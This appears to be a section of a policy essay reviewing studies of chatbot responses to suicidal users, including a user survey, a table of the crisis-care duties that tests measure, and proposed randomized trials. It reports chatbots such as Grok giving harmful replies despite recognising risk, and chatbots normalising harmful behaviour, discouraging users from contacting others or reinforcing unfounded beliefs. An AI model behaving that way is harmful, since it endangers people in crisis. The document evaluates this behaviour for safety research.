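Detecting a user's risk did not reliably prevent harmful replies. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations and still produced harmful replies in most of them. A law that requires only better detection would not address this problem.

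The exact percentages may be unreliable. Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether the definitions of harmful behaviour made sense, but they don't report checking the software's labels against human labels for the same conversations. The software was also an OpenAI model, and it was grading another OpenAI model. Either problem could easily explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5, but would not easily explain the larger gap between Claude and Character.AI.

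### What users say about using chatbots in a crisis

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a reply would help a real person. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults, 51.5% of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. In the whole sample, 74.8% said talking to a chatbot was often or very often helpful or a relief, and 3.0% said it was often or very often harmful.

People with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as other respondents but more harm. They relied more on the chatbot and more often said it had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these had happened to 44.1% of people with no active suicidal thoughts and to 90.5% of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. Sicker people may get worse replies from chatbots, or they may notice and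 remember bad replies more, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, but Varadarajan and colleagues detected no link between these suggestions and contacting a professional. Participants had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted if a chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer. The survey relied on memory and measured everything at once, so people who were already willing to call a friend may have been more likely to have conversations in which the suggestion came up. The result is still a reason to test whether such suggestions lead people to seek help.

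A chatbot should ask what keeps a suicidal user from seeking help. One participant was afraid to tell a professional because nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they were hospitalized. Repeating a hotline number wouldn't solve that, and it might do harm, since participants who got generic or repetitive replies also tended to report worse outcomes. A chatbot that asked about the barrier could help work out who might stay with the husband.

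Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to a suicidal disclosure. The favourite reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed crisis resources. Participants were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. A live transfer would therefore suit some users and drive others away, which supports offering it as a choice.

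### Which duties the tests measure

| Duty | Who measured it, and how |
| --- | --- |
| Ask about suicide | Bentley and colleagues required a direct question; Nepal and colleagues counted any question about the user's state |
| Assess the danger | Liao and colleagues checked whether replies matched the seriousness of the risk; nobody tested a full safety assessment |
| Refer the person to help | All of the tests of longer conversations |
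| Persist after a refusal | Nepal and colleagues |
| Avoid displacing other people | Nepal and colleagues, Bentley and colleagues and Liao and colleagues |
| Make a safety plan | Nobody tested a whole plan, only parts such as coping advice |
| Transfer the person to a human | Nobody |
| Confirm that help arrived | Nobody |
| Supervise and review serious cases | Nobody |

The last three duties depend on the company, so testing the model alone can't show whether the company meets them. An outside tester could check a transfer or an alert, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with parental notifications, but only the company could let auditors examine its reviewers' decisions.

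### Why nobody knows whether better replies save lives

A simulated user can't attempt suicide, so these tests can only compare a chatbot's replies with what experts consider good practice. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that no evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict outcomes for real users at high risk. A chatbot's VERA-MH score may therefore not reflect whether it helps people or prevents deaths.

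A randomized trial could show which response works better when a user refuses a referral. One group's chatbot would repeat the referral, while the other group's would ask what stood in the way and help the user contact someone they trusted. Both groups would always have the crisis number, so neither would get less than chatbots commonly offer now. The company would assign each account to one group so that no user switched between approaches, and an independent board would stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

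The easiest outcome to measure is whether users contacted another person within a week. Nepal and colleagues call for experiments on this kind of help-seeking. A few thousand participants might be enough for such an experiment, but this measure would not show whether users became safer, because someone can call a hotline once and be in as much danger a month later.

A trial that measured suicide attempts or deaths would need many more people. If 5% of participants would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and the better approach prevented one attempt in ten, the trial would need about 57,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.5% would otherwise die by suicide, and the approach prevented one death in ten, it would need about 600,000. No university could recruit that many suicidal people, but OpenAI has enough users at risk to do so.

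Counting those outcomes would be harder than finding participants. Researchers would have to match chatbot accounts to hospital and death records, which requires users' real names and consent. People who chose a chatbot to keep their suicidal thoughts secret are the least likely to consent, and the chatbot's reply may matter most for them.

A company could avoid the matching by introducing a new protocol in randomly chosen regions first and comparing emergency visits and suicide deaths there with those in other regions. This would include the secretive users without identifying anyone. But most people who die by suicide in a region may never have mentioned suicide to that chatbot, so a real benefit could be too small to see in the regional figures.
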